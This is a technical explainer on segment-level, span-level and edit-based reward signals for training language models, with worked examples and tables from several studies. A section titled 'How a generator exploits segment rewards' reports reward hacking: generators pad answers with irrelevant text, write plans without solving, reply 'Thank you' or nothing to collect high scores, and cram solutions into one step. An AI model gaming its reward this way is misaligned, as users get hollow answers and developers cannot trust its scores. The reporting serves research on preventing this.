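Nikulkov argues that annotating steps and tokens by hand is too laborious for the amount of data used in modern training. Qiu and colleagues say that people struggle to label steps whose correctness is ambiguous, and that single tokens are even harder to label. If they are right, inferred scores are the only option for large datasets, even if human labels would be better.

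The amounts of data in these experiments support the argument less well than one might expect. PRM800K contains 800,000 human step labels, while Nikulkov's main training set has about 80,000 preference pairs and Qiu and colleagues' has about 64,000. Labelling a step and comparing two outputs take different amounts of work, so these counts do not measure effort, but they show that human segment labels can be collected on at least the scale of these experiments. The OpenAI team also estimated that labelling mainly convincing wrong answers made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

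The argument also conflates how detailed the labels are with who provides them. Qiu and colleagues describe their training data as human preferences, but the pairs come from UltraFeedback, which its title describes as AI feedback. Much of the saving in that experiment therefore comes from using a model as the annotator, and a model could just as well label sentences.

Ambiguity is a more serious objection. For example, the relevance model has trouble with background information. But whole-answer preferences are also ambiguous, as the holistic model's 57.2% accuracy suggests, and inferring sentence scores from them cannot remove that uncertainty.

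How much accuracy inferred scores give up is clearest on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which models must identify errors in step-by-step mathematical solutions. Nikulkov trained a version of the reward model on mathematical solutions labelled only by their final answers, and compared its F1 with that of a process reward model trained on step labels:

| Source of problems | Step labels (72B model) | Inferred from final answers (8B model) | Difference |
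|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.3 | 68.9 | 18.4 |
| MATH | 80.6 | 47.7 | 32.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 74.3 | 34.8 | 39.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 71.1 | 28.3 | 42.8 |
| Average | 78.3 | 44.9 | 33.4 |

The gap is smallest for grade-school problems and more than twice as large for the hardest ones. Uesato and colleagues had also found that an outcome reward model learns to judge steps in grade-school problems. Both results fit the idea that final answers reveal less about individual steps as problems get harder. But the model with step labels is also nine times larger, and a larger model would probably have its greatest advantage on hard problems. Its step labels also need not come from people, since Nikulkov mentions a mathematical reward model whose step labels came from a language model. The table is therefore evidence for step labels in general, but only weak evidence that people have to write them.

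There is even less evidence for open-ended text. Qiu and colleagues give one example answer, in which their model rewards two useful suggestions and penalises a complaint, but they do not measure how often its sentence scores match human judgments. QA-Feedback would suit such a test because the same workers provided both preferences and span labels for its questions. Researchers could train one model on the span labels and another, with inferred sentence scores, on the preferences, then compare how well they predict the errors that workers marked in new answers.

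## Training a generator with a reward for each segment

Once reward models can score segments, a developer still has to decide how to combine their scores and at which tokens the generator should receive them. Wu and colleagues settled both points in one formula, which they used with PPO:

reward at token t = (sum of w_k × R_k over all segments that end at t) − β · log [p(token t) / p₀(token t)]

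R_k is the score from one of the three reward models (relevance, factuality or completeness), and w_k is the weight the developer gives that model. The sum is zero for most tokens, because most tokens do not end a segment. A token that ends a sub-sentence receives the relevance score. If it also ends a sentence, it receives the factuality score too, and the last token of the answer receives all three.

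The other term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, applied to each token. It equals β log(p/p₀), where p is the generator's current probability for the token and p₀ is the starting model's. Wu and colleagues set β to 0.3 for question answering, so a token whose probability has doubled receives a penalty of 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21, which is substantial relative to the segment rewards.

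### A worked example

In the main experiment the weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the generator answers the sunlight question like this:

Sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth. Light travels at 30,000 kilometres per second.

The clause about the third planet is true but irrelevant, and the second sentence is relevant but false. Suppose the reward models detect both faults and give the whole answer a completeness score of 0.2.

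| Text | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward at its last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight takes … the Earth, | +1 | | | 0.3 |
| which is the third planet from the Sun. | −1 | +1 | | −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Light travels at 30,000 kilometres per second. | +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.06 = −0.14 |

The rewards add up to 0.36 before the penalty. If the generator received that total as a single score at the end, every token in the answer, including "30,000", would be credited with all of it. With segment rewards, a token is credited only with the rewards that come after it. Ignoring discounts, that is 0.36 for the opening clause, 0.06 for the irrelevant clause and −0.14 for the false sentence. The false sentence still lowers the credit of the text before it, even though it no longer gets credit for that text.

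PPO can reduce this sharing with a setting called λ, which shrinks the influence of later rewards by a constant factor per token. At λ = 0.99, an unexpected reward 20 tokens later keeps 82% of its influence, and at 0.95 it keeps 36%. Wu and colleagues tried several values for each method and found that 0.95 worked best with segment rewards and 0.99 with a single reward, whose influence has to extend back across the whole answer.

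The irrelevant clause earns a positive reward because the factuality score for its sentence is added at the same token. But the clause lowers the sentence's total reward to 0.5. If the generator had put a full stop after "Earth", that token would have earned 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

### Detoxification: the same total, paid out earlier

Wu and colleagues' experiment on toxic language comes close to changing only the placement of the reward, whereas their question-answering experiment also changes the kind of feedback. For the toxicity experiment, they trained GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model, to continue prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. The reward came from Perspective, an existing classifier that gives a text a toxicity score P between 0 and 1. Perspective was trained on millions of human-labelled online comments, and Wu and colleagues collected no new span labels.

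The holistic reward was 1 − P(whole text), paid at the end. The sentence reward was the drop in toxicity that each sentence caused, or the rise with a minus sign. If the score starts at 0 and stands at 0.05, 0.60 and 0.55 after three successive sentences, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05. When one adds them up, the intermediate scores cancel:

[P(start) − P(s₁)] + [P(s₁) − P(s₁s₂)] + [P(s₁s₂) − P(s₁s₂s₃)] = P(start) − P(whole text)

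The sentence rewards here total −0.55, and the holistic reward is 0.45. The difference is 1 whatever the generator writes, so both schemes rank all continuations of a prompt in the same order. Without discounting, they also give the same update on average, because at any token the future rewards under the two schemes differ only by an amount that the earlier sentences have already fixed. Sentence rewards can help only by making each update less noisy.

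| Generator | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity is the highest score among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts and three training runs. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. Sentence rewards reduced toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for the holistic reward, and did so much faster during training. The size of the effect is surprising because the continuations were at most 48 tokens long, enough for only a few sentences.

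Wu and colleagues searched the same grid of settings for both runs and chose a drift penalty of 0.1 for the sentence rewards and 0.3 for the holistic reward. They also found that a lighter penalty lowers toxicity but raises perplexity. The lighter penalty could therefore explain part of the lower toxicity, but not the greater fluency. A more serious limitation is that Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so the experiment does not show whether human readers would have found the text less toxic.

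### Results on long answers

For QA-Feedback, Wu and colleagues started from a generator fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers. They trained one copy with the three segment-level and answer-level rewards and another with the holistic preference model, and they fine-tuned a further model on human answers to all 3,853 training questions. The fine-grained reward models then scored each system's answers to 948 test questions:

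| Generator | Sub-sentences with a relevance fault | Sentences with a factual fault | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human answers (starting model) | 48.7% | 25.1% | −0.05 |
| All human answers | 49.2% | 24.4% | 0.04 |
| Starting model + preference reward | 51.8% | 21.9% | 0.10 |
| Starting model + fine-grained rewards | 48.7% | 18.4% | 0.14 |

The gaps between the last two rows are unlikely to be due to chance. If the answers contain about as many labelled segments as the training data did, the gap is roughly 2.5 standard errors for factual faults and 3 for relevance faults, although this treats segments of the same answer as independent. But the scores come from the same reward models that the last generator trained against, so its scores could rise without real improvement.

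Human judgments are the better test, and they showed a similar pattern when the workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. The system trained with fine-grained rewards made the fewest factual errors of the four. The preference reward also greatly reduced factual errors but made answers less relevant than before training. No method improved relevance much. Two answers to the question about Canada's prime minister in 1920 illustrate the difference. The preference-trained generator ended with a sentence giving the years in which Arthur Meighen led the Conservative Party, and the generator trained with fine-grained rewards wrote the same text without that sentence.

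The workers also compared answers in pairs. The table shows Wu and colleagues' percentages as counts and adds a sign test. The test excludes ties and gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split the remaining judgments at least this unevenly.

| Fine-grained rewards compared with | Better | Worse | Tie | Probability under chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, completeness | 46 | 23 | 131 | 0.01 |
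| Preference reward, completeness | 39 (19.5%) | 19 (9.5%) | 142 | 0.01 |
| All human answers, completeness | 44 | 34 | 122 | 0.31 |
| Preference reward, overall quality | 61 (30.5%) | 49 (24.5%) | 90 | 0.29 |

The gain in completeness over preference training is probably real. The lead in overall quality could easily be due to chance, and confirming it would take about 600 questions if the true percentages match those observed. Wu and colleagues also describe their generator as more complete than the one trained on all the human answers, but these counts are not enough to establish that. A tie on overall quality would still be respectable, since only the preference-trained generator had trained on overall preferences.

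The experiment does not show which feature of the fine-grained rewards helped. They arrive earlier than the preference reward, separate the types of fault, and come from reward models that predict their own labels more accurately than the preference model does. The researchers also tuned the weights of the three rewards until all three rose during training, while the preference reward has nothing comparable to tune. One further run could have isolated the effect of placement by using the same three scores but giving their weighted total (0.36 in the worked example) at the last token.

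### Competition between the rewards

Relevance and completeness pull in opposite directions, because a longer answer omits less and digresses more. During training, the relevance reward rose for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell first and then recovered. To see what each reward model contributed, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the generators on development questions:

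| Reward models in use | Average length | Sub-sentences without a relevance fault | Sentences without a factual fault | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 101.8 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| Without relevance | 179.3 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
| Without factuality | 78.1 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| Without completeness | 93.9 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

When trained without the relevance reward model, the generator copied large parts of the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, it recounted the salvage operation month by month and gave the total cost of the disaster twice. The generator trained without the factuality reward model answered the same question in one sentence, but gave the cost of the entire disaster as the cost of raising the ship.

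The formula explains much of this. It adds up rewards instead of averaging them, so another sentence raises the total whenever its own reward is positive. Before any effect on completeness or the drift penalty, a sentence with a single clause that is true but irrelevant earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 with the standard weights and 0.5 without the relevance model. Removing the relevance model lowered the share of sentences without a factual fault from 82.5% to 77.1%. But if the average sentence length stayed the same, each answer had about 76% more sentences, and its total factuality reward rose by nearly half.

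Developers can also adjust the style of the answers by changing the reward weights, which a holistic preference model doesn't allow. Wu and colleagues lowered the weight for relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 and kept the others fixed. The average length of test answers rose from 75 to 110, the completeness score from −0.23 to 0.24, and the share of sentences without a factual fault from 76% to 86%. The share of relevant sub-sentences fell from 64% to 43%. The researchers also read the outputs for 30 questions and found the expected pattern in 24.

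### How a generator exploits segment rewards

Copying true but irrelevant passages is a mild case of *reward hacking*, in which a generator raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Segment rewards create more opportunities for it because the generator controls how many segments it writes and where they end. Under Wu's formula, for example, a generator could in principle get more relevance rewards by splitting one good statement into several clauses with commas. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that dense rewards are not necessarily better, and that a generator may learn to write steps that only look plausible.

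In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed such failures in mathematics. They trained a reward model on the human step labels in PRM800K and used its scores to train small open-weight generators from Alibaba's Qwen family. When they summed the step rewards in the usual way, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the generator's average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30.

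This happened because the reward model gave high scores to steps that restate the problem or describe a plan, since they contain little that could be wrong. Solutions often open with a few such steps. Suppose two planning steps score 0.8 each and the calculation that follows scores −0.5. The sums of rewards from each step onwards are then 1.1, 0.3 and −0.5. Training on these sums makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, until the generator writes plans without solving anything.

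Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst score, −0.5 in this case, and later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the reinforcement learning code, they multiply each reward by a weight and then add as before:

new reward for step i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ exp(−r_j / T)

With a small T (0.1 in the experiments), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest reward, so extra good steps can no longer compensate for a bad one. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the generator needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as with rewards for correct final answers alone.

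Reward hacking still returned at around step 270. The generator began to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the reward model gave these replies high scores. The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening does not reflect whether a solution follows. A third failure came from the baseline that the researchers subtracted from the rewards. One version penalised answers with more steps, so the generator began to put the whole solution into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of step rewards.

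What helped most was an occasional check on the outcome. Cheng and colleagues supplied known final answers for a tenth of the problems and added a reward for getting them right:

| Generator | Step rewards only | Final-answer rewards only | Step rewards + final answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

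These are averages over the five tests, using each run's best checkpoint. The combination had the highest average every time, but its largest lead, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes almost entirely from one test of 40 problems. On the other four tests, the three versions of that generator are within a point of one another. Even with the outcome check, doubling the weight of the step rewards led the generator to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

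Wu's completeness reward partly serves the purpose of the outcome check, because it scores the whole answer and would penalize an empty reply for omitting everything. The scale of the segment scores also affects how long the answers are. The textbook gives one common choice, the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. This reward is never above zero, so another step cannot raise the total, and a generator trained on it alone would learn to stop early. Wu's scores of +1 and −1 encourage longer answers when most segments are acceptable. Averaging over segments would remove both incentives, but it would also let a generator offset one serious error with many trivial true statements.

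### Segment rewards derived from ordinary preferences

Most work in 2025 and 2026 on segment rewards for open-ended text has used preference pairs and no human segment labels. It still provides evidence about where in a text to place rewards, because researchers can assign the same reward model's scores at different points.

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut answers into phrases of up to about twenty tokens. They start a new phrase wherever the starting model is very uncertain about the next token, because they expect words within a phrase to be easier to predict than the start of the next one. They train a reward model to score each phrase so that the average score predicts which of two whole answers people preferred. During PPO, they divide each phrase's reward equally among its tokens.

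The table shows results for Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model. Language models judged the answers against reference answers on two sets of prompts.

| Reward model, and how the generator receives its scores | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Answer length (characters) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 | 25.1% |
| Whole-answer model, once per answer | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 | 31.3% |
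| Sentence model, per sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 | 32.8% |
| Phrase model, per phrase | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| Token model, per token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 | 27.2% |
| Phrase model, once per answer | 27.2% | 28.2% | 2,079 | 30.9% |
| Whole-answer model, per phrase | 14.4% | 6.5% | 691 | 11.1% |

Smaller segments do not always work better. Sentence rewards raised the win rate before correction for length, but the answers were a fifth longer, and after the correction sentence rewards did slightly worse than a single reward. On Arena-Hard, token rewards did worse than a single reward with this generator but better with two others. Phrase rewards did best with all three generators.

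In Yin's comparison, giving the generator the phrase model's scores phrase by phrase instead of once per answer raised its results by about 4 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval and 3 on Arena-Hard. This comparison is less clean than the one on toxicity, because the single reward is the average of the phrase scores and the phrase-by-phrase version is a sum, so the totals differ too. In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a generator with sentence rewards likewise won 55.8% of comparisons against one that received the same reward model's score once per answer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) reports a related result for models that act over many steps in interactive tasks. Merging learned step rewards into the final reward brought a modest gain over ordinary reinforcement learning, and keeping them separate brought a larger one.

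The last row of the table shows that scoring segments with an ordinary reward model can make a generator worse. When Yin and colleagues scored phrases this way, the generator ended up worse than before training. Qiu and colleagues also got poor results when they scored sentences this way. Their own generator beat one trained on these sentence scores in 76.5% of comparisons, but beat one that received the same model's score once per answer in only 58.5%.

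Even a suitable reward model's scores need careful scaling. Typical phrase scores change over the course of an answer, so Yin and colleagues standardise each score using the typical mean and spread at its position. Without any such adjustment, the phrase method had a length-corrected win rate of 19.6%, far below the 27.1% for a single reward.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, use an ordinary reward model to score only complete answers. They replace one sentence at a time with alternatives, measure how much the score of the whole answer changes, and use these changes to divide the original score among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the resulting generator was preferred 53% of the time and a generator trained with a single reward 36.5% of the time. The full method also beat a version that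 divided the score only among sentences (54.5% to 35.4%) and one that worked only at the token level (48.6% to 41.6%). The token-only version was more prone to instability early in training, particularly at high learning rates. Chen and colleagues argue that a preference for a whole answer is too noisy to divide so finely.

Their method gives every sentence a positive share of the answer's total reward, so all the rewards in an answer have the same sign. If the original sunlight answer scores −1, the false sentence might receive −0.6 and the true opening sentence −0.2. The opening sentence is penalised less than it would be under a single reward, but it is still penalised for an error elsewhere in the answer. In a good answer, one false sentence would likewise receive a small positive reward. Wu's reward models can give true and false sentences opposite signs because annotators had judged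 such sentences separately.

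## Training a generator on marked spans, edits and feedback-guided revisions

A segment reward model can score outputs that nobody has annotated, but errors in its scores carry over to the generator. Developers can also train the generator directly on the annotated outputs, without a reward model. A marked span identifies words that should become less likely, and an edit or revision also supplies words that should become more likely.

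### Losses on marked text

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a training text, including the wrong ones. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) changed this for machine translation, using MQM annotations that professional translators had made for evaluation campaigns in 2020 and 2021. The annotations cover about 59,000 translations, roughly ten per source text, from systems that were on average better than the small generator being trained.

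The method gives different losses to different parts of a translation:

- Unmarked tokens before the first error get the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log p(token).
- Each marked span gets the loss −w × log(1 − p(span)), where p(span) is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight w is 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation.
- Unmarked tokens after the first error get no loss. The generator should learn not to make the error, so it has little use for learning how to continue after one.

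The loss on a marked span is near zero if the span is already improbable. It applies to the span as a whole because annotators often mark more than the faulty word. In "30,000 kilometres per second", only the number is wrong. Suppose the generator gives "30,000" a probability of 0.4 and "kilometres" a probability of 0.95. If each token had its own loss, training would push down the raw score of "kilometres" more than twice as hard as that of "30,000", because the push is proportional to the token's probability. With the span loss, the push is proportional to one minus that probability, so it is twelve times as strong on "30,000" as on "kilometres". But if the generator gave the wrong number a probability near one and the unit a much lower probability, most of the push would fall on the unit.

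Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the results on MetricX, an automatic measure of translation errors on which lower is better:

| Training | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| All tokens | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Unmarked tokens only | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Unmarked tokens, with the loss on marked spans | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| The same, without unmarked text after the first error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

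Penalising the marked errors helped a little. For English–German, leaving out the text after an error helped more than twice as much, but for Chinese–English it made no difference.

A much simpler use of the annotations came close to these results. When the researchers added human reference translations to the data, the full method scored 2.88 for English–German and 3.97 for Chinese–English. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the references and the error-free translations scored 2.95 and 4.00. Selecting the error-free translations requires one yes-or-no judgment per translation, and this approach achieved about 95% of the total improvement. The remaining difference was statistically significant for English–German. DPO, using preference pairs based on each translation's total error points, did worse than plain fine-tuning on three of four automatic scores.

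No human judged the resulting translations, and MetricX had been trained on the same annotations. In the main comparison, the full method also came first or tied for first on COMET, a metric that had not been trained on them.

For now, the method needs humans to mark the errors. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro mark errors in their generator's translations, its character-level F1 against human annotators was only 0.19. Professional translators in the study by Riley and colleagues scored 0.31 to 0.35 against one another on a slightly different measure.

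As in the token rewards of Xu and colleagues, an edit can take the place of highlighting. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, compare an answer with its revision and find the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Their method, FIGA, then minimises

loss = − Σ log p(new token) + 0.5 × Σ log p(removed token)

Tokens that appear unchanged in both versions have no weight and serve only as context.

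The second sum is risky because log p has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by making a removed token ever less likely. Guo and colleagues therefore penalise a removed token only if the generator gives it a probability above about 0.55. When Zhang and colleagues tried an unlimited penalty of this kind on marked spans, their English–German score worsened from 2.94 to 3.48.

ChatGPT wrote the 17,333 revisions in this experiment, with a good reference answer as a guide, so this too is only indirect evidence about human feedback. The generator was Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Its average over seven measures rose from 31.7 to 34.9, compared with 33.1 for PPO with almost five times as much data and 32.7 for DPO. The ablations are more informative:

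| Version of FIGA | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 34.9 |
| No penalty on removed tokens | 34.2 |
| Some weight on unchanged tokens | 33.0 |
| Reference answers in place of revisions | 31.1 |
| Penalty on every removed token | 28.1 |

The average combines different scales, and the 0.7 points that the penalty adds come entirely from TruthfulQA, because its gains and losses on the other six measures cancel out. In both experiments, most of the benefit came from choosing which text to imitate. Penalizing bad text added little, and it did serious damage when nothing limited the penalty.

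Training on the reference answers worked less well than training on the revisions, even though the reference answers had higher reward-model scores. Guo and colleagues attribute this to how much each differs from the generator's own answer. Turning that answer into the revision took about 39 edits on average, compared with 76 for the reference, so training on the revision requires a smaller change in the generator's behaviour.

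### Learning from written feedback

A person who writes "the speed of light is ten times too low, which makes the travel time wrong as well" has neither marked a span nor made an edit. A language model can make the edit instead. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, proposed the following procedure:

1. The generator writes an output.
2. A person writes feedback on it.
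3. A language model reads the prompt, the output and the feedback, and writes several revisions.
4. A scoring rule selects the revision that deals best with the feedback.
5. Fine-tuning raises the probability of that revision given the original prompt alone.

The last step omits the feedback, so the generator learns to produce the corrected answer on the first attempt, without feedback from users.

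The researchers wrote feedback on 100 summaries of Reddit posts, and an OpenAI model wrote 20 revisions of each summary. For each one, they selected the revision whose embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) was closest to that of the feedback. Evaluators preferred summaries by GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 100 selected revisions to the Reddit users' own summaries 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the results are promising but preliminary.

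In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 5,000 pieces of feedback from paid annotators. The annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary in any form they liked. They also wrote an ideal summary. Evaluators preferred these summaries to the Reddit users' 72% of the time, so they set a higher standard than before.

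The old selection rule, which used embeddings, did no better than a random choice on the new feedback. It had worked when the researchers wrote the feedback themselves and described what the summary should contain, but many annotators wrote feedback in other ways. The researchers instead asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the feedback, and averaged its answers to five versions of the question. The revisions it chose beat randomly chosen ones 56% of the time. Choosing the longest revision won 65% of the time, which suggests that evaluators liked longer summaries.

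| Generator | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% ± 1.6 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the first summaries | 27.3% ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% ± 1.7 |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% ± 1.9 |

The revisions lead the human summaries by only about one standard error if the two measurements are independent, and the first summaries by less than two. The large jump comes from the reward model, which was trained on ordinary comparisons and has to choose among 64 attempts at every summary. The reward model's row also comes from a separate evaluation. Even when the OpenAI model had not been fine-tuned on revisions, the reward model's choice among 64 of its summaries beat every fine-tuned generator.

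The researchers also told the model to improve its summaries without giving it any feedback. Evaluators preferred these revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for revisions with feedback and 69.1% when the selection rule chose among five. Two equally good summaries would each be preferred 50% of the time, so about two-thirds of the gain before selection required no human feedback. The feedback did affect the content, as revisions addressed its most important point 50% of the time when the model had read it and 31% when it had not. No generator was fine-tuned on revisions written without feedback, so the feedback's contribution to the final generator is unknown.

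Programs are easier to judge because software can run them. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) used 974 short Python problems, each with tests. They selected problems that CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, a small open model, had failed in all 30 attempts. For each one, an annotator picked a wrong program that looked easy to repair, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and then repaired it with as few changes as possible. For instance, one annotator explained that a program summed all the elements of a list when it should first have selected every other element. Each example took an average of 27 minutes and cost $23.

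Without fine-tuning, CodeGen used feedback poorly. Given one worked example, it repaired only 13.8% of programs within ten tries. That figure fell to 4.0% when the researchers swapped in feedback on a different program, so the content of the feedback did matter. They then fine-tuned a copy of CodeGen on 44 of the human repairs to act as the reviser. It repaired 78 of 128 other programs (61%) at least once in 30 tries, and one passing revision of each repaired program went into the training set for the final generator.

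| Fine-tuning data | Solved in one try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The collection's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's revisions, from its own feedback | 25% | 59% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| The reviser's revisions, from human feedback | 36% | 68% |

The comparison with InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, replaces the human feedback and also swaps the reviser trained on human repairs for one that had seen only two examples. The 11-point gap therefore measures the combined value of the human feedback and repairs. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow as models improved. The 3-point lead over human repairs, on 100 test problems, could easily be noise.

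The revisions had their clearest advantage over the collection's own solutions, which were also correct. Chen and colleagues found that CodeGen assigned low probability to more of those solutions than of the revisions, so learning them required larger changes to the model. This fits the FIGA result, and GPT-3 likewise predicted the revised summaries better than the human ones. However, fine-tuning on the revised summaries moved GPT-3 further from its starting point than fine-tuning on the human ones did. This surprised Scheurer and colleagues, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that revisions work because they require less change.

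Steps 4 and 5 discard every revision except the best. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) keeps the same goal but treats the model that has read the feedback as a teacher for the model that has not. It weights each revision in the training objective by how well it answers the original prompt, so training can make a bad revision less likely instead of just discarding it.

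### Preference pairs from a chain of revisions

An answer and its revision also form a preference pair, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. The two differ in fewer irrelevant ways than independently written answers do.

CH-Wang and colleagues built such pairs from their annotators' likes and dislikes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, each answer with the highlights, the reasons and the source document. They asked it to fix one disliked span at a time, from left to right, and write out the whole answer after each fix. It could change the surrounding text where the fix required it. If an automatic check on the edit distance between versions found that a step changed too much, Llama rewrote the chain. The 277 answers produced 1,303 steps.

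Take an answer with two disliked spans. The chain has three versions, a⁰, a¹ and a², and the researchers compared several ways of making pairs from it:

- first edits: a¹ is better than a⁰;
- full rewrites: a² is better than a⁰;
- stepwise edits: a¹ is better than a⁰, and a² is better than a¹.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama on the final versions and then trained it on the pairs. For comparison, they trained another copy on the annotators' ordinary choices between two answers. Four people compared the resulting generators' answers to 40 new prompts, making 263 judgments, and a language model made 2,898 judgments on 138 prompts. The results are Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

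| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final versions only, no pairs | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edits | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

Stepwise edits' 169-point lead over ordinary comparisons corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. Because there were so few human judgments, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81%. The lead is even larger with the model judge. Stepwise edits did not significantly beat full rewrites with either judge, so a developer may be able to skip the intermediate versions and ask for one complete rewrite.

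First edits did much worse than the reduced set of stepwise edits, at least according to the model judge, although both sets contain 277 pairs, each differing by one fix. The obvious difference is that first edits address only the earliest complaint in each answer, while the stepwise set draws on complaints throughout.

Training on the final versions alone brought no improvement, but pairing them with the originals gained more than 200 points. In FIGA, by contrast, nearly all of the gain came from imitation. One possible reason is that Llama wrote these revisions itself. They contain little that it could not already write, so the useful information may be in how they differ from the originals.

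CH-Wang and colleagues found that training with DPO on stepwise edits, which produce near-identical pairs, could make the generator degenerate catastrophically. An ambiguity in DPO, explained by D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, probably contributes. DPO's loss depends only on how the better answer's probability changes relative to the worse one's. If training halves the better answer's probability and cuts the worse one's to a tenth of its starting value, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.62 (with β at 0.1), although the generator has become less likely to write either answer. When two answers share nearly all their tokens, most changes to the generator move both probabilities in the same direction, so this outcome is hard to avoid.

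D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed losses that specify whether each answer's probability should rise or fall. One raises the better answer's probability and lowers the worse one's. Another, APO-down, lowers both, but the worse one's more, and is meant for generators that already write better answers than those in the data. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses for every kind of pair, and APO-down did best in validation for all the pairs made from revisions. Their most successful generator was therefore trained with a loss designed to make the revised answers less likely. They suspect that versions from the middle of a chain may be worse than the original in some respects, for example because half the answer is in a new style and half in the old. They consider the choice of a suitable loss an open question.

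The experiment also didn't test whether Llama could revise its answers well without the human highlights. Other work suggests that such revisions would help too. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to 32,000 answers by Llama 3 8B, without human feedback. Training Llama on pairs of originals and revisions raised its score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions, by 7.65 points. This worked better than training on pairs in which a model chose the better of two answers, or on pairs of one answer by Llama and one GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. Small differences within a pair therefore seem to be valuable whether a human or a model identifies the faults. However, GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than the model whose answers it revised, while CH-Wang's Llama revised its own answers and may have depended more on the annotators' highlights.

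### Edits by users and professional writers

People who use a language model to draft an email often correct the draft before sending it, and the software can record both versions at no extra cost. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) examines three ways of learning from these edits. The first trains the generator to imitate the edited text. The second trains it on the original and edited texts as a preference pair. The third trains another model to predict how much editing a draft will need, then uses reinforcement learning to train the generator to minimise that amount.

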